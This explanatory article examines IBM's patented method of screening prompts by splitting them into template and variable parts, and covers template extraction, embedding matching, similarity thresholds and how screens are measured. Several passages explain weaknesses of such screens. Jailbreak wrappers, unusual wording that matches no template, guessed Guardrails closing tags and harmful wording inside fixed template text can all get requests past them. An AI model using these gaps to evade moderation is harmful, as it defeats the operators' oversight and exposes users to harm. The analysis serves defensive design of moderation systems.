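# Prompt-template classification of harmful requests before they reach a large language model

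## What the method does and where it was set out

Prompt-template classification screens requests before they reach a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The system keeps a collection of patterns drawn from earlier requests. When a new request arrives, the system finds a similar pattern, uses it to separate the stock wording from the words the user supplied, and grades the user's words for harm. If it grades them as harmful, it alters the request before passing it to the model.

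*Responsible prompt recommendation* (De Santana, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the whole method. It is a United States patent, number 12619822 B2, owned by IBM, with six named inventors. IBM filed the application on 9 January 2024. The application became public on 10 July 2025, according to *Vagner Figueredo de Santana*, Trea's web listing of the first-named inventor's patents. The US patent office granted the patent on 5 May 2026.

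### Prompts, templates and where moderation can act

A prompt is the full text sent to a language model, including both the instruction and the input. It can be as short as "tell me about cats", an example from de Santana and colleagues, but they note that most prompts are more complex. People tell the model to adopt a persona, list the steps of a task, set the length of the answer, paste in a reference text or give samples of what they want.

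A lot of this wording recurs. An online shop that wants its product descriptions in French sends the same instruction thousands of times, each time with a different description attached. A prompt template is a reusable pattern with fixed wording and one or more gaps to fill. *Challenges and Opportunities for Responsible Prompting* (Santana, 2024), a set of tutorial slides by the patent's first-named inventor, includes a sample template that begins "I want you to act as a [noun]", where only the noun changes from one prompt to the next.

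Software developers use templates for practical reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends them in its documentation because a developer can swap in new content without rewriting the prompt, test odd inputs by changing only the variable portion, and track changes to the core wording separately. A developer who writes a template already knows where the variable text goes, whereas the IBM method starts with finished prompts and has to derive the template from them.

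Moderation is any attempt to stop a language model from producing harmful material. A system can inspect the prompt before generation, monitor the text during generation and cut the answer short, or check the complete answer before passing it to the user. Checking the prompt saves computation because the large model doesn't run on rejected prompts. However, this check uses only the request, and an innocent-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer.

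Developers can do a simple check on a prompt without a template store. Anthropic advises them to have a small, fast model (its example is Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024) read the user's text first and reply with one letter for harmful and another for safe. The instruction to the small model is itself a template, with fixed wording around a gap for the user's text. The small model judges all of that text at once and gives a yes-or-no verdict. IBM's own Granite Guardian models do the same, and IBM's *Sample foundation model prompts for common tasks* lists them as returning "Yes" or "No" for harmful content. The patented method instead isolates one part of the prompt and gives that part a level of harm.

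### What counts as harmful

De Santana and colleagues present the invention as help for inexperienced users rather than as protection against attackers. They write that good prompts take time and knowledge of the subject, and that a newcomer may lack the skill to get content from a model responsibly. The word "recommendation" in the title is consistent with this purpose, as is IBM's separately published prompt recommender, which suggests sentences to add or remove as the user types and lets the user decide.

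Their definitions are correspondingly loose. Responsible prompting "produces an improved result" from a model used as its makers designed or intended. Harmful prompting leads to a socially harmful result, a result that does not use the model as intended, or "an otherwise undesirable result".

The last phrase could cover almost anything. Under this definition, harmful prompting includes asking for instructions to poison someone, and also asking an airline's booking assistant for a recipe, which is outside its purpose. A vague prompt that produces a dull essay arguably qualifies too, because the user did not want that result. The definition does not settle whether the user, the operator or the public decides what is undesirable, so two companies could train the same system on different ideas of harm and both meet it.

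Both definitions also depend on the result, which does not exist yet when the prompt is screened. A classifier that sees only the prompt therefore has to estimate what the prompt would produce. The definitions also don't cover every prompt. A plain request that gets a plain, adequate answer produces no improved or undesirable result, so it is neither responsible nor harmful.

### Claim 1, step by step

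The claims of a patent are the numbered sentences that fix its legal scope. This one has twenty. Claim 1 describes a method, claim 7 a computer program and claim 15 a computer system, all with the same sequence of steps, and the other seventeen add details to one of those three. The order of the steps is easier to follow with an example, which is invented here for illustration and does not come from the patent. Suppose that a company has kept these prompts from its staff:

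- "Write an email asking a customer for feedback."
- "Write an email asking a supplier for an invoice."
- "Write an email asking a tenant for a forwarding address."

The method first uses a natural language processing algorithm to generate a template from the collected prompts. Here the obvious template is "Write an email asking [someone for something]". The system then uses the template to split every prompt in the collection into a fixed part, which the patent calls the "invariant portion", and a variable part, which it calls the "variant portion". In "Write an email asking a customer for feedback", the fixed part is "Write an email asking" and the variable part is "a customer for feedback".

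The system then trains a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to sort the variable parts into categories. Claim 1 describes the training material only as "prompt text data". A classifier of this kind normally learns from examples already labelled with the right answer, so a person or another program would have to decide beforehand which variable parts are harmful and how harmful they are. Claim 1 has no step for that decision, although the finished system's behaviour depends heavily on it.

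Once trained, the classifier assigns a category to a variable part from the collection. Every category has a level of harm, and "each level corresponds to a different type of adjustment". Under claims 2 and 3, a category can also be designated "responsible" or "harmful".

When an employee types a new prompt, such as "Write an email asking a bank customer for her password," the system searches its template store for a template whose similarity to the prompt is above a threshold. Claim 1 does not specify the threshold or how to compute similarity. It also has no step for when no template is similar enough, which matters in practice because people constantly write prompts unlike any stored template. An engineer would have to choose whether to pass such a prompt to the model, block it, or send it to another check.

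In the example, the prompt matches the email template, which the system uses to find the variable part, "a bank customer for her password". The classifier then puts that text in a category with a level of harm. If the category is designated as harmful, the system automatically adjusts the variable part according to that level. Claims 4 and 5 name two adjustments, removing the variable part and replacing it with different text. Removing it here would leave "Write an email asking", and the model would have to guess the rest. Replacing it with "a customer for feedback" would make a usable prompt, but the employee would get an email she didn't request.

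Finally the adjusted prompt goes to the language model, which produces the answer.

The adjustment is automatic, and claim 1 includes no step that informs the user of it, despite the word "recommendation" in the title. Claim 6 adds a message to the user, but only to point out a responsible portion. The system classifies the variable part of a *second* prompt as responsible, then identifies the variable part of the *first* prompt to the user as responsible. This looks like a drafting slip, since the first prompt is the one that claim 1 has just adjusted for harm. Claims 14 and 20 repeat it.

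The other feature is that the classifier grades only the variable part. This works for the email example, where the stock wording is harmless. It would also work for many jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful question in reusable wording meant to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. RePD, a separately published defence, looks for the harmful question inside wording of that kind. Grading only the variable part works badly for "Write a phishing email to [my neighbour]", because "my neighbour" is harmless by itself. The system might still handle this case if the classifier also considers the template as context. Claim 1 describes classification "using the selected prompt template", which could mean this, but could equally mean that the system uses the template only to separate out the variable part and then ignores it.

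### One classifier, two jobs

Claim 1 uses the same trained classifier to select the template for a new prompt and then to classify the variable part. This is strange because the classifier was trained to sort variable parts, and the system can't identify the variable part of a new prompt until it has a template.

The claim language does not specify how this is done, but at least two methods would work in principle. The system could split the new prompt differently with each of several templates and have the classifier score the resulting pieces. Or it could use the classifier's internal numerical representation of a text to measure how close the prompt is to each stored template.

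The patent's abstract and summary describe the same step without the classifier, saying only that the system selects a template that is similar enough. They are also broader in that they refer to "a model" where claim 1 has a large language model, and neither ties levels of harm to types of adjustment or calls the adjustment automatic. Applicants often start with broad claims and narrow them when an examiner objects that earlier work already covers them, and the summary often keeps the broad version. That may have happened here, and the classifier could have been given its double role more to satisfy the patent office than for engineering reasons. This is a guess from the wording, and confirming it would require the record of the examination.

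A patent claim generally covers only systems that include every element in it, so a product that uses one program to find the template and another to grade harm might fall outside claim 1 as written. A weakness in a shared classifier could also cause errors in both the choice of template and the harm grade.

### What a patent is evidence of

An invention does not have to perform well to be patented. The US statute allows a patent on a "new and useful" process or machine, a phrase that an examiner quotes against an unrelated Microsoft application in Prosecution Insights' *IMPLICIT PROMPT REWRIWTING*. Examiners compare the claims with earlier publications and judge whether the description would let a skilled person build the invention. They do not run it on test data, and the applicant need not have built a working version. In practice, "useful" means the invention has a believable purpose,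 which a screen that missed half of all harmful prompts would still have.

The grant therefore establishes that IBM claimed this sequence of steps and that the patent office accepted the claims. It is not evidence that the method catches harmful prompts at a tolerable rate or that anyone uses it in a product. Claim 9 adds program instructions to meter a customer's use and generate an invoice, which shows that the drafters provided for selling the program as a paid service but does not commit anyone to offering one. The claims include no accuracy figure and no required number of harm levels.

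### Measuring a screen

To measure how well a screen works, a tester runs it on prompts already known to be harmful or harmless and counts the outcomes. The made-up counts below are for a screen that receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

| | Screen flags it | Screen lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful prompts that the screen flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the screen flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

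Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are. If the same screen, with the same recall and false positive rate, receives 10,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, it still flags 80 of the harmful ones but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision falls from 64% to about 14%. In most ordinary services, harmful prompts are rarer than one in a hundred, so precision measured on a test set that is half harmful gives little idea of how many flags would be false alarms in real use.

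All of these measures require a yes-or-no verdict, so a system with graded levels of harm has to set a threshold. The IBM method flags a request when its category is designated "harmful", then alters the prompt rather than refusing it. A false positive therefore changes the user's request, possibly without her knowing.

The *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Suppose that all 100 harmful prompts in the table are jailbreak attempts and that the screen lets 20 through. The language model is also trained to refuse such requests, and in this example it refuses 14 of the 20 and answers 6. If none of the 80 altered prompts draws a harmful answer, the attack success rate is 6%. With a model that refuses nothing, the same screen would give a rate of 20%, so a low rate may be due more to the model's own refusals than to the screen.

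The condition about the 80 altered prompts matters because a system that adjusts prompts can flag a harmful request, rewrite it poorly and pass on something that still works as an attack. Such a prompt would raise both the screen's recall and the attack success rate.

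## How a prompt is split into a fixed and a variable part

The harm classifier in the IBM method grades only the text in a template's gap, so what it can catch depends on where the gap begins and ends. Claim 1 does not specify which "natural language processing algorithm" makes the template. In practice, the split can come from the developer who wrote the template, a program that compares many prompts, or a language model.

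### When the developer wrote the template

A developer's template marks where the variable text goes, for example with braces. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes the template "Write a poem about the following topic: {USER_INPUT}". The application keeps the fixed and variable text separate until it sends the prompt, so nobody has to infer the split.

IBM's *Building reusable prompts* shows developers how to turn a finished prompt into a template. For example, "Write a story about a dog" becomes "Write a story about a {animal}". IBM chooses variables by asking whether replacing a word would change the prompt's meaning. In a longer example, a thank-you note to workshop attendees, it identifies five: the event, the attendees, two topics and the tone. "Thank you" would also pass this test, since replacing it with "complaint" changes the meaning. The developer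 keeps it fixed because she wants a template for thank-you notes, so the split depends on what she plans to reuse as well as on the words.

Amazon Bedrock, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running language models, lets developers mark which part of a prompt to moderate. Its filter, Guardrails, normally checks the whole prompt. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes how the developer's program can put tags around the user's text so that Guardrails checks only the tagged text. This is useful when a prompt also contains the developer's instructions and pages from a company manual. Checking only the tagged text is also faster and cheaper.

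The tags have to be hard to guess. If the closing tag never changes, a user can type it halfway through her message, and Guardrails will skip everything she writes after it. AWS therefore recommends a new random tag ending for every request. The developer also has to be right about which text is safe, because Guardrails won't check a manual page outside the tags, even if someone has tampered with it. If there are no tags, Guardrails checks the whole prompt, but its filter for prompt attacks doesn't work.

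### Gaps in real applications

Developers publish many of their templates on GitHub. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) examined 2,163 templates from open-source applications and sorted the templates' gaps into four kinds.

| What goes in the gap | Example | Templates with such a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main material to work on | a document | 50.9% |
| Short setting or detail | a language, a username | 43.4% |
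| User's question | a query | 24.5% |
| Background | chat history | 19.5% |

The shares add up to 138%, so the average template has about 1.4 of these kinds. Mao and colleagues don't report how many gaps each template has, although they note that developers often include several short settings in one. The shares are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting, and it was right on 81% of 80 sampled records.

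About 60% of the gaps for user questions are in the last third of the template. Gaps for the main material tend to be near the beginning or the end. Putting long material first can help a model follow the developer's instructions. In a small test by Mao and colleagues, Llama 3 scored 4.63 out of 5 for following the instructions when they came after the material, and 3.72 when they came before it. Because the material can come first, a program that looks for a template can't assume that the opening words are fixed.

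In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 distinct prompts from Python code on GitHub. They divided each prompt into blocks by function, with an average of 6.85 blocks per prompt. Gaps to be filled with supporting text make up 16% of the blocks, or about 1.1 per prompt, not counting gaps for questions.

Of the prompts that use supporting text, 94% take it as input through a gap in the template. Of the prompts with a question or task, 70% take that as input. The 70% matters more for moderation because the request itself is usually in a gap. The most-copied template in the collection, which appears 580 times, tells the model to answer in detail from the context provided, and has one gap for the context and another for the question. Its fixed wording doesn't indicate what the user wants, so grading the question gap is almost the same task as grading an ordinary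 chat message.

Both studies draw on public code, and Basmov and colleagues searched for only two common ways of sending prompts, so companies' private applications may differ.

### Deriving a template from a collection

Without the developer's template, a program has to work from finished prompts. Suppose that it has these three:

- "Write a short story about a dragon for children"
- "Write a short story about a lost dog for children"
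- "Write a short story about robbing a bank for children"

A person can derive the template by hand by comparing the prompts word by word from the left until they differ, then doing the same from the right. All three prompts begin with "Write a short story about" and end with "for children", so the template is "Write a short story about [subject] for children". The variable parts are the words in between, which are "a dragon", "a lost dog" and "robbing a bank".

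Log parsers do something similar automatically. A server records its activity in lines such as "Send file file_01", and each line comes from a statement in the source code with fixed words and slots for details. A log parser recovers the pattern from the lines. Drain, a parser that He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing*, built for machine logs, not for prompts, works through them one at a time:

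1. It replaces obvious variables, such as network addresses, using search patterns that the developer supplies.
2. It sorts the line by its number of words.
3. It sorts the line again by its first word, or by its last word if that looks more likely to be fixed. A word with a digit in it, for example, is probably a variable.
4. It compares the line with each template that remains, and calculates the share of the template's fixed words that appear in the same positions in the line.
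5. If the highest share reaches a threshold, the line joins that template, and an asterisk replaces every word that differs. Otherwise the line becomes a new template.

The sorting saves time because Drain then compares each line with only a few templates. *System Log Parsing* (2022), a survey of such programs, calls Drain an archetypal example of this approach.

Drain would only partly separate the fixed and variable parts of the story prompts. The dragon prompt has nine words and becomes a template. The dog prompt has ten, so Drain doesn't compare it with the dragon prompt and makes it a second template. The bank prompt also has ten words and begins with "Write", so Drain compares it with the dog prompt. They match in seven of the ten positions, a similarity of 0.7. This is above the starting threshold of 0.5 for a text without digits, so Drain groups the two prompts, and their template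 becomes "Write a short story about * * * for children". This gives the same variable parts for the dog and bank prompts as the derivation by hand. The dragon prompt remains a separate template with no variable part.

Drain has an optional step for merging templates of different lengths. It finds the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. For the dragon and dog prompts the result is 8/9, or 0.89. This is below the merging threshold of 0.95 that He and colleagues used, so the two would not be merged.

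A lower threshold would bring them together but split the variable part of the bank prompt in two. All three prompts have an "a" somewhere between "about" and "for", so lining them up by their common words gives "Write a short story about [ ] a [ ] for children". The variable part of the bank prompt becomes "robbing" and "bank", neither of which is as informative as "robbing a bank".

The main threshold also rises as Drain finds gaps. For a text without digits it is

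min(1, 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂(n + 1)),

where n is the number of words that asterisks have replaced. A single asterisk is enough to raise it to 1. From then on, a prompt has to contain every fixed word in the right position. "Write a short story about a lost cat for kids" has six of the seven fixed words, a similarity of 0.86, so Drain would make it a new template. This strictness does little harm in logs, because a program prints the same fixed words every time. People writing prompts say "kids" one day and "children" the next.

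He and colleagues tested Drain on logs from 11 systems. It scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on a measure that combines precision and recall and counts a decision as correct when it groups two lines from the same template. These results are weak evidence of how Drain would perform on prompts. One of the log collections has more than 11 million lines from only 29 templates, and He and colleagues needed the merging step for just one of the 11. Prompts made from one template vary far more in length than such log lines, since a gap can hold a single word or a whole document.

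Later log parsers fix some of these weaknesses. *SCOPE* (2026) extends Drain by searching for a template from both ends of a line. This might help with prompts whose fixed wording comes after the variable part, although SCOPE is also built for machine logs.

### Templates that are too general or too specific

The same bank prompt can fit several templates, and the classifier's input changes with each one.

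| Template | Variable part of the bank prompt |
|---|---|
| [anything] | the whole prompt |
| Write [anything] | "a short story about robbing a bank for children" |
| Write a short story about [subject] for children | "robbing a bank" |
| Write a short story about a [noun] for children | none, because the prompt doesn't fit |
| Write a short story about robbing a bank for [audience] | "children" |

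The template "Write [anything]" is too general. A program could produce it by grouping the story prompts with requests for emails and poems. The classifier might still detect the robbery, but it would be processing almost the whole prompt, as an ordinary filter does. Adjustments would also be crude, because removing the variable part leaves only the word "Write".

Comparing only the dragon and dog prompts from left to right produces the template "Write a short story about a [noun] for children", because both have "a" after "about". This template is too specific to fit the bank prompt, and a store of templates like this would need a new entry for every small change in wording.

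The last template in the table is worse for moderation than either. It could come from a collection in which many people asked for bank-robbery stories for different readers. Comparing prompts identifies the repeated words, which can be the harmful ones. The classifier then receives only "children", as it received only "my neighbour" in the phishing example. A person could catch this by reading each template before it is stored, which is much less work than reading every prompt, but claim 1 doesn't require it.

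With Drain, the order in which prompts arrive can also spoil a template. Suppose "Write a short letter to a lost friend for me" arrives between the dog prompt and the bank prompt. It matches the dog prompt in six of ten positions, enough to pass the starting threshold, and the template becomes "Write a short * * a lost * for *". The bank prompt then matches only four of the six fixed words and no longer fits.

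### Asking a language model to make the split

A language model can propose a split for a single prompt without comparing it to other prompts. It can guess from its training which words people are likely to change, and it can treat "kids" and "children" as the same audience. RePD has a model do a similar split using known jailbreak templates.

Most of the available measurements are for an easier task than the one a screening system has to do. Basmov and colleagues had a language model label the question and the supporting text in each prompt as fixed or varying. One expert checked 100 prompts and found the label correct for 94% of the questions and 95% of the supporting texts. But these prompts came from source code, where a varying part usually still appears as a placeholder such as "{question}". The model had to interpret those placeholders, whereas a screening system receives the prompt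 after the application has filled them in.

Mao and colleagues used Llama 3 to extract their 2,163 templates from 4,210 prompts, but they don't report how accurate the extraction was. They did check how well the same model labelled the components of a prompt, such as the role, the instruction and the examples, and it labelled all of them correctly in 66% of the sampled prompts. Labelling components is a different task from finding a gap, but the result suggests that splitting a whole prompt into components is harder than labelling gaps that someone has already marked.

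It is also unclear which part of a finished prompt should count as variable. In "Write a short story about robbing a bank for children", a model could reasonably mark "robbing a bank", "children", both, or even "short story". Each choice would suit some developer, but if the model marks the subject in one prompt and the audience in the next, the classifier gets two different kinds of text from the same pattern. The model must also run on every prompt, and the text it reads may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

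### Prompts with no template

Free conversation may not contain a template. IBM's prompt tool doesn't let users define variables in chat mode. Basmov and colleagues exclude chat prompts from their collection, describing them as ad hoc and one-off, and Mao and colleagues write that general prompts usually lack placeholders. Neither group measured how much wording people repeat when they chat. Public collections such as WildChat, which has a million conversations, contain the kind of data needed to measure this.

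The fixed part of a prompt is the wording it shares with other prompts from the same template, so the term has no clear meaning for a message written once, such as "my sister hasn't spoken to me since the wedding, should I call her?" A template can always be invented for such a message by treating all of it as variable or all of it as fixed. Neither split is useful, because the classifier receives the whole message in the first case and nothing in the second.

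Follow-up messages are even harder to match to a template. Suppose a user asks for "a short story about two friends for children" and then writes "now have them rob a bank". The second message fits none of the story templates and makes sense only after the first. AWS suggests that developers may want to check only the newest message in a conversation if Guardrails has already checked the earlier ones. A filter set up this way would process the message about the robbery without the story request that gives it context.

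Some chat messages follow a pattern. People reuse phrases such as "explain [topic] like I'm five", or copy long prompts from websites and change a few words. Jailbreaks often spread this way too.

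## How a new prompt is matched to a stored template

To decide which template, if any, fits a new prompt, the screening system can compare the wording directly or use a numerical representation of the meaning. Claim 1 of the IBM patent allows either approach.

### Matching the words

The strictest approach turns each template into a search pattern. The pattern for "Write a short story about [subject] for children" matches any prompt that has those fixed words in that order, with any text in place of "[subject]". A match also extracts that text, which is the variable part of the prompt. But the pattern does not match a prompt that ends in "for kids" instead of "for children".

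Matching by word overlap allows more variation in wording. A common measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Write a short story about a dragon for children" and "Write a short story about robbing a bank for children" share seven of ten words, which gives 0.7. "Compose a brief tale on a dragon for kids" means almost the same as the first prompt, but the two share only three of thirteen words, which gives 0.23.

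A developer can loosen a pattern by listing synonyms, but then it may match in the wrong place. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern that looks for "buy", "need", "purchase" or "get" followed by a product name. When a shopper wrote "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", the pattern extracted "it in black" as the product. A harm classifier that received only the extracted text couldn't identify the product the shopper wanted.

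### Matching by embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Embedding models learn to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, such as "kids" and "children". MiniLM and gte-base, two small models in the experiments below, produce lists of 384 and 768 numbers, respectively.

The usual way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

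The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a new prompt has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and the store has two templates, A at (2, 1, 2) and B at (2, −1, 2). All three vectors have a Euclidean length of 3.

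- Template A: (1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- Template B: (1×2 + 2×(−1) + 2×2) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44

A threshold of 0.5 accepts only template A. The score of 0.89 doesn't mean the match has an 89% chance of being right.

The system also needs an embedding for the template, which is a text with a blank in it. It could embed the template with a placeholder in the blank, or average the embeddings of earlier prompts made from that template. Chakraborty and colleagues use an average.

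### Long gaps and long templates

An embedding represents the whole prompt, including the variable part, so a long variable part can lower the prompt's similarity to its template. Real embeddings are much less tidy, but as a rough model, suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, the word counts of the fixed and variable parts. An eight-word instruction by itself is (8, 0). With a two-word variable part, the prompt is (8, 2), and its cosine similarity to the instruction is 0.97. With an 80-word customer complaint as the variable part, the prompt is (8, 80), and the similarity falls to 0.10, although every word of the instruction is still there.

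Comparing only the fixed wording would solve this, but the system can't tell which wording is fixed until it has a template. Search patterns avoid this problem by trying to split the prompt the way each stored template implies, but they only match prompts that follow the template's wording closely.

GenCache, the system that Chakraborty and colleagues built, uses both methods. It is a cache, a program that saves work by reusing earlier results, and it handles a new prompt as follows:

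1. It computes the prompt's embedding.
2. It finds the group of earlier prompts whose average embedding is closest.
3. It checks the prompt against a search pattern stored with that group.
4. If the pattern fits, a small stored program extracts the variable text and builds the answer. Otherwise the prompt goes to the language model.

The lookup takes about 0.06 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for a call to the language model. A screening system could use the first three steps almost unchanged. A long variable part could send the prompt to the wrong group in step 2, where it would not match the pattern.

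A matcher can also embed pieces of the prompt separately. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes a cache that learns where to divide each prompt and compares the embeddings of the pieces. It learns from pairs of prompts labelled by whether they should get the same answer. A template matcher would need different labels, because two prompts from one template usually need different answers.

A template matcher could also try deleting stretches of a long prompt to see whether any template's score jumps. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) didn't test this, but in *Similarity Is Not Validity* they study attacks that add text to a copy of a common question. Deleting the added text makes the remainder more similar to the original question.

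Long fixed wording can give prompts almost identical embeddings even when their requests differ. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, found such pairs among chat prompts that shared a long instruction, such as one beginning "You are the text completion model". Matching these prompts is a serious error in a system that reuses answers, but it is the desired result in template matching.

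### Nearest match or threshold

A system that always takes the nearest template will match every prompt, even one that fits no stored template. If the store in the worked example contained only template B, the system would choose it with a score of 0.44. It would also match a message about whether to call a sister after a wedding, perhaps to the template for customer emails, and then split the message in a meaningless place.

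A threshold lets the system return no match when no template is similar enough. With a threshold alone, though, several templates may match, and claim 1 doesn't specify which to use. Semantic caches, which return a saved answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one, usually combine the two rules by finding the nearest stored prompt and then checking whether its score reaches the threshold.

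A badly chosen similarity threshold can fail to reject any prompts. Kulkarni and colleagues used a threshold of 0.55 with MiniLM, for which two random prompts have a similarity of about 0. When they switched to gte-base and kept the same threshold, every prompt matched, because random pairs average 0.69 to 0.76 under that model. A company that replaced its embedding model without resetting the threshold would have the same problem, and its records would show a 100% match rate.

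### When nothing matches

The operator has to decide what happens to a prompt that matches no template. In an invented example, 3,000 of a service's daily prompts match no template, and 30 of those are harmful. The general classifier has the same recall (80%) and false positive rate (5%) as the example screen in the first section.

| Policy for unmatched prompts | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | Extra work |
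|---|---|---|---|
| Pass them to the model | 0 of 30 | 0 of 2,970 | none |
| Block them | 30 of 30 | 2,970 of 2,970 | none |
| Send them to a general classifier | 24 of 30 | about 149 of 2,970 | 3,000 classifier runs |

Passing prompts that match no template is the worst choice against an attacker, who can avoid the harm check by using unusual wording. Blocking them could work for an application that writes all its own prompts from a few templates, since an unmatched prompt suggests something has gone wrong. In a chat service, blocking would stop most ordinary conversation. Sending unmatched prompts to a general classifier is the most practical choice for mixed traffic, but a company with a good classifier might reasonably use it for every prompt.

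The system could also treat the whole unmatched prompt as the variable part and give it to the existing harm classifier. This avoids a second classifier, but the existing one was trained on short fragments such as "a customer for feedback" and may do badly on whole prompts.

The policy for unmatched prompts affects where to set the threshold. When a cache finds no match, the language model writes a new answer, which takes time and money but is safe. Cache designers can therefore raise the threshold whenever they worry about errors. But in a screen that passes unmatched prompts, raising the threshold lets more prompts skip the harm check.

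A language model could check borderline matches. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that checking before answering adds a model call to many requests, and proposes checking afterwards, which benefits only later requests. A later check could also improve a template store, but it would come too late to stop the harmful prompt that triggered it.

### Thresholds in semantic caches

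Most measurements of similarity thresholds for prompts come from semantic caches. An early paper, *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024), tested cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9 and recommended 0.8, which matched up to 68.8% of queries, with more than 97% of the matches correct.

Later results were less encouraging. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that about 10% of matches were wrong at a threshold of 0.70 on pairs of similar questions from Quora. With a second model re-scoring the matches and a threshold of 0.97, this fell to 3%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the valid matches.

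*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on 60,000 prompts, made by having a language model reword 3,500 real chat prompts. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Rule for accepting a match | Prompts matched | Wrong matches, as a share of all prompts | Wrong matches, as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 0.97 | 67% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
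| Fixed threshold, 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Fixed threshold, 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| vCache, error limit 5% | 54% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Raising the fixed threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 removed almost half of the matches and barely improved the accuracy of the rest, so it reduced errors mainly by matching fewer prompts. Schroeder and colleagues found a likely reason in a separate collection of 45,000 classification prompts, where right and wrong matches had almost the same average similarity (0.84 and 0.85). As Zhang and colleagues point out, if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, any threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one.

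vCache does better because it learns a separate rule for each stored prompt. It estimates the probability that a match with similarity *s* is correct as

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))),

where *t* is the similarity at which a match is as likely to be right as wrong, and γ controls how sharply the probability rises around that point. The best thresholds for individual prompts in the classification collection ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. Templates probably vary as well, because prompts from a template with a one-word gap stay close together, while prompts from a template with room for a document spread out.

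To learn these rules, vCache sometimes requests a new answer from the language model and compares it with the saved one to check whether the match would have been right. A template matcher can't label its matches this way because the model's answer doesn't show which template the prompt came from, so a person or another program would have to label some of them. Even with automatic labels, vCache is slow to start. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that it reuses no answer from a stored prompt with fewer than four labels, and that 33% to 64% of its decisions involved such prompts.

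Thresholds also stop working when the traffic changes. Cui and colleagues set one on the first 10% of a stream of classification prompts, aiming for wrong answers to at most 1% of prompts. Because the prompts arrived sorted by category, the later ones differed from the earlier ones, and the final error rate was 11 to 13 times the limit. In Schroeder and colleagues' tests, the error rate of fixed thresholds kept rising as more prompts arrived and the store grew. After 150,000 web searches, even a threshold of 0.99 had given wrong answers to 1.7% of them.

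An operator can detect this by checking a random sample of accepted matches, as Cui and colleagues do in their own cache. If a reviewer checks 5% of the matches and finds three wrong, the estimate for the unchecked 95% is 3 × 0.95/0.05, or 57 wrong matches. This estimate is correct on average even when the traffic changes. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) recommends judging an embedding model by the precision of the matches it would accept at each threshold, because a model can rank candidates well and still have no usable threshold.

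Error rates for semantic caches don't carry over to template matching, because a cache counts a match as wrong if the two prompts need different answers, even when they share a template. Chakraborty and colleagues generated 10,000 shopping requests from the template "I want to buy {item}, under the price range of {price}" and ran them through GPTCache, a popular semantic cache, with MiniLM and a threshold of 0.95. GPTCache matched 90.92% of them to an earlier request, and every saved answer was wrong because the product or price differed. For template matching, all of those matches were correct, and the errors were the 9% or so of prompts that GPTCache failed to match even though their fixed wording was identical. When the wording varied slightly, it matched 88.71%. The test used only one template, so it doesn't measure how often GPTCache would match a prompt to the wrong template.

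In a trial on 298 faults of five types in Microsoft's cloud services, GenCache's task was closer to choosing among templates. In three cases (1%), a match led the system to the wrong troubleshooting document. This is a good result, but machine-written alerts are much more regular than prompts from people. IBM's prompt recommender has its own default thresholds for matching sentences.

### Negation and opposites

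Embeddings can also give high similarity scores to texts with opposite meanings. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), a version of gte-base scored a sentence's similarity to its paraphrase at 0.82 and to its negation at 0.94. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the negation and reject the paraphrase. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports the same weakness for pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and trains an embedding model on extra examples of negation to reduce it.

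Part of the effect comes from how people write. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) notes that a negation usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase can change almost all of them. In its test texts, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.06 for full rewrites. In a simple comparison, reversing a text moved its embedding less than rewriting it in all 180 cases. When the test controlled for shared wording, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings therefore register negation, but a one-word reversal can still pass a similarity threshold because the rest of the text is the same.

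The effect on templates depends on where the negation is. "List foods that are safe for a dog with [condition]" and "List foods that are not safe for a dog with [condition]" have the same gap, so a system that confuses them still extracts the right condition. The mistake is harmless if the system edits the user's own prompt, but if it rebuilds the prompt from the stored template, the user gets an answer to the opposite question.

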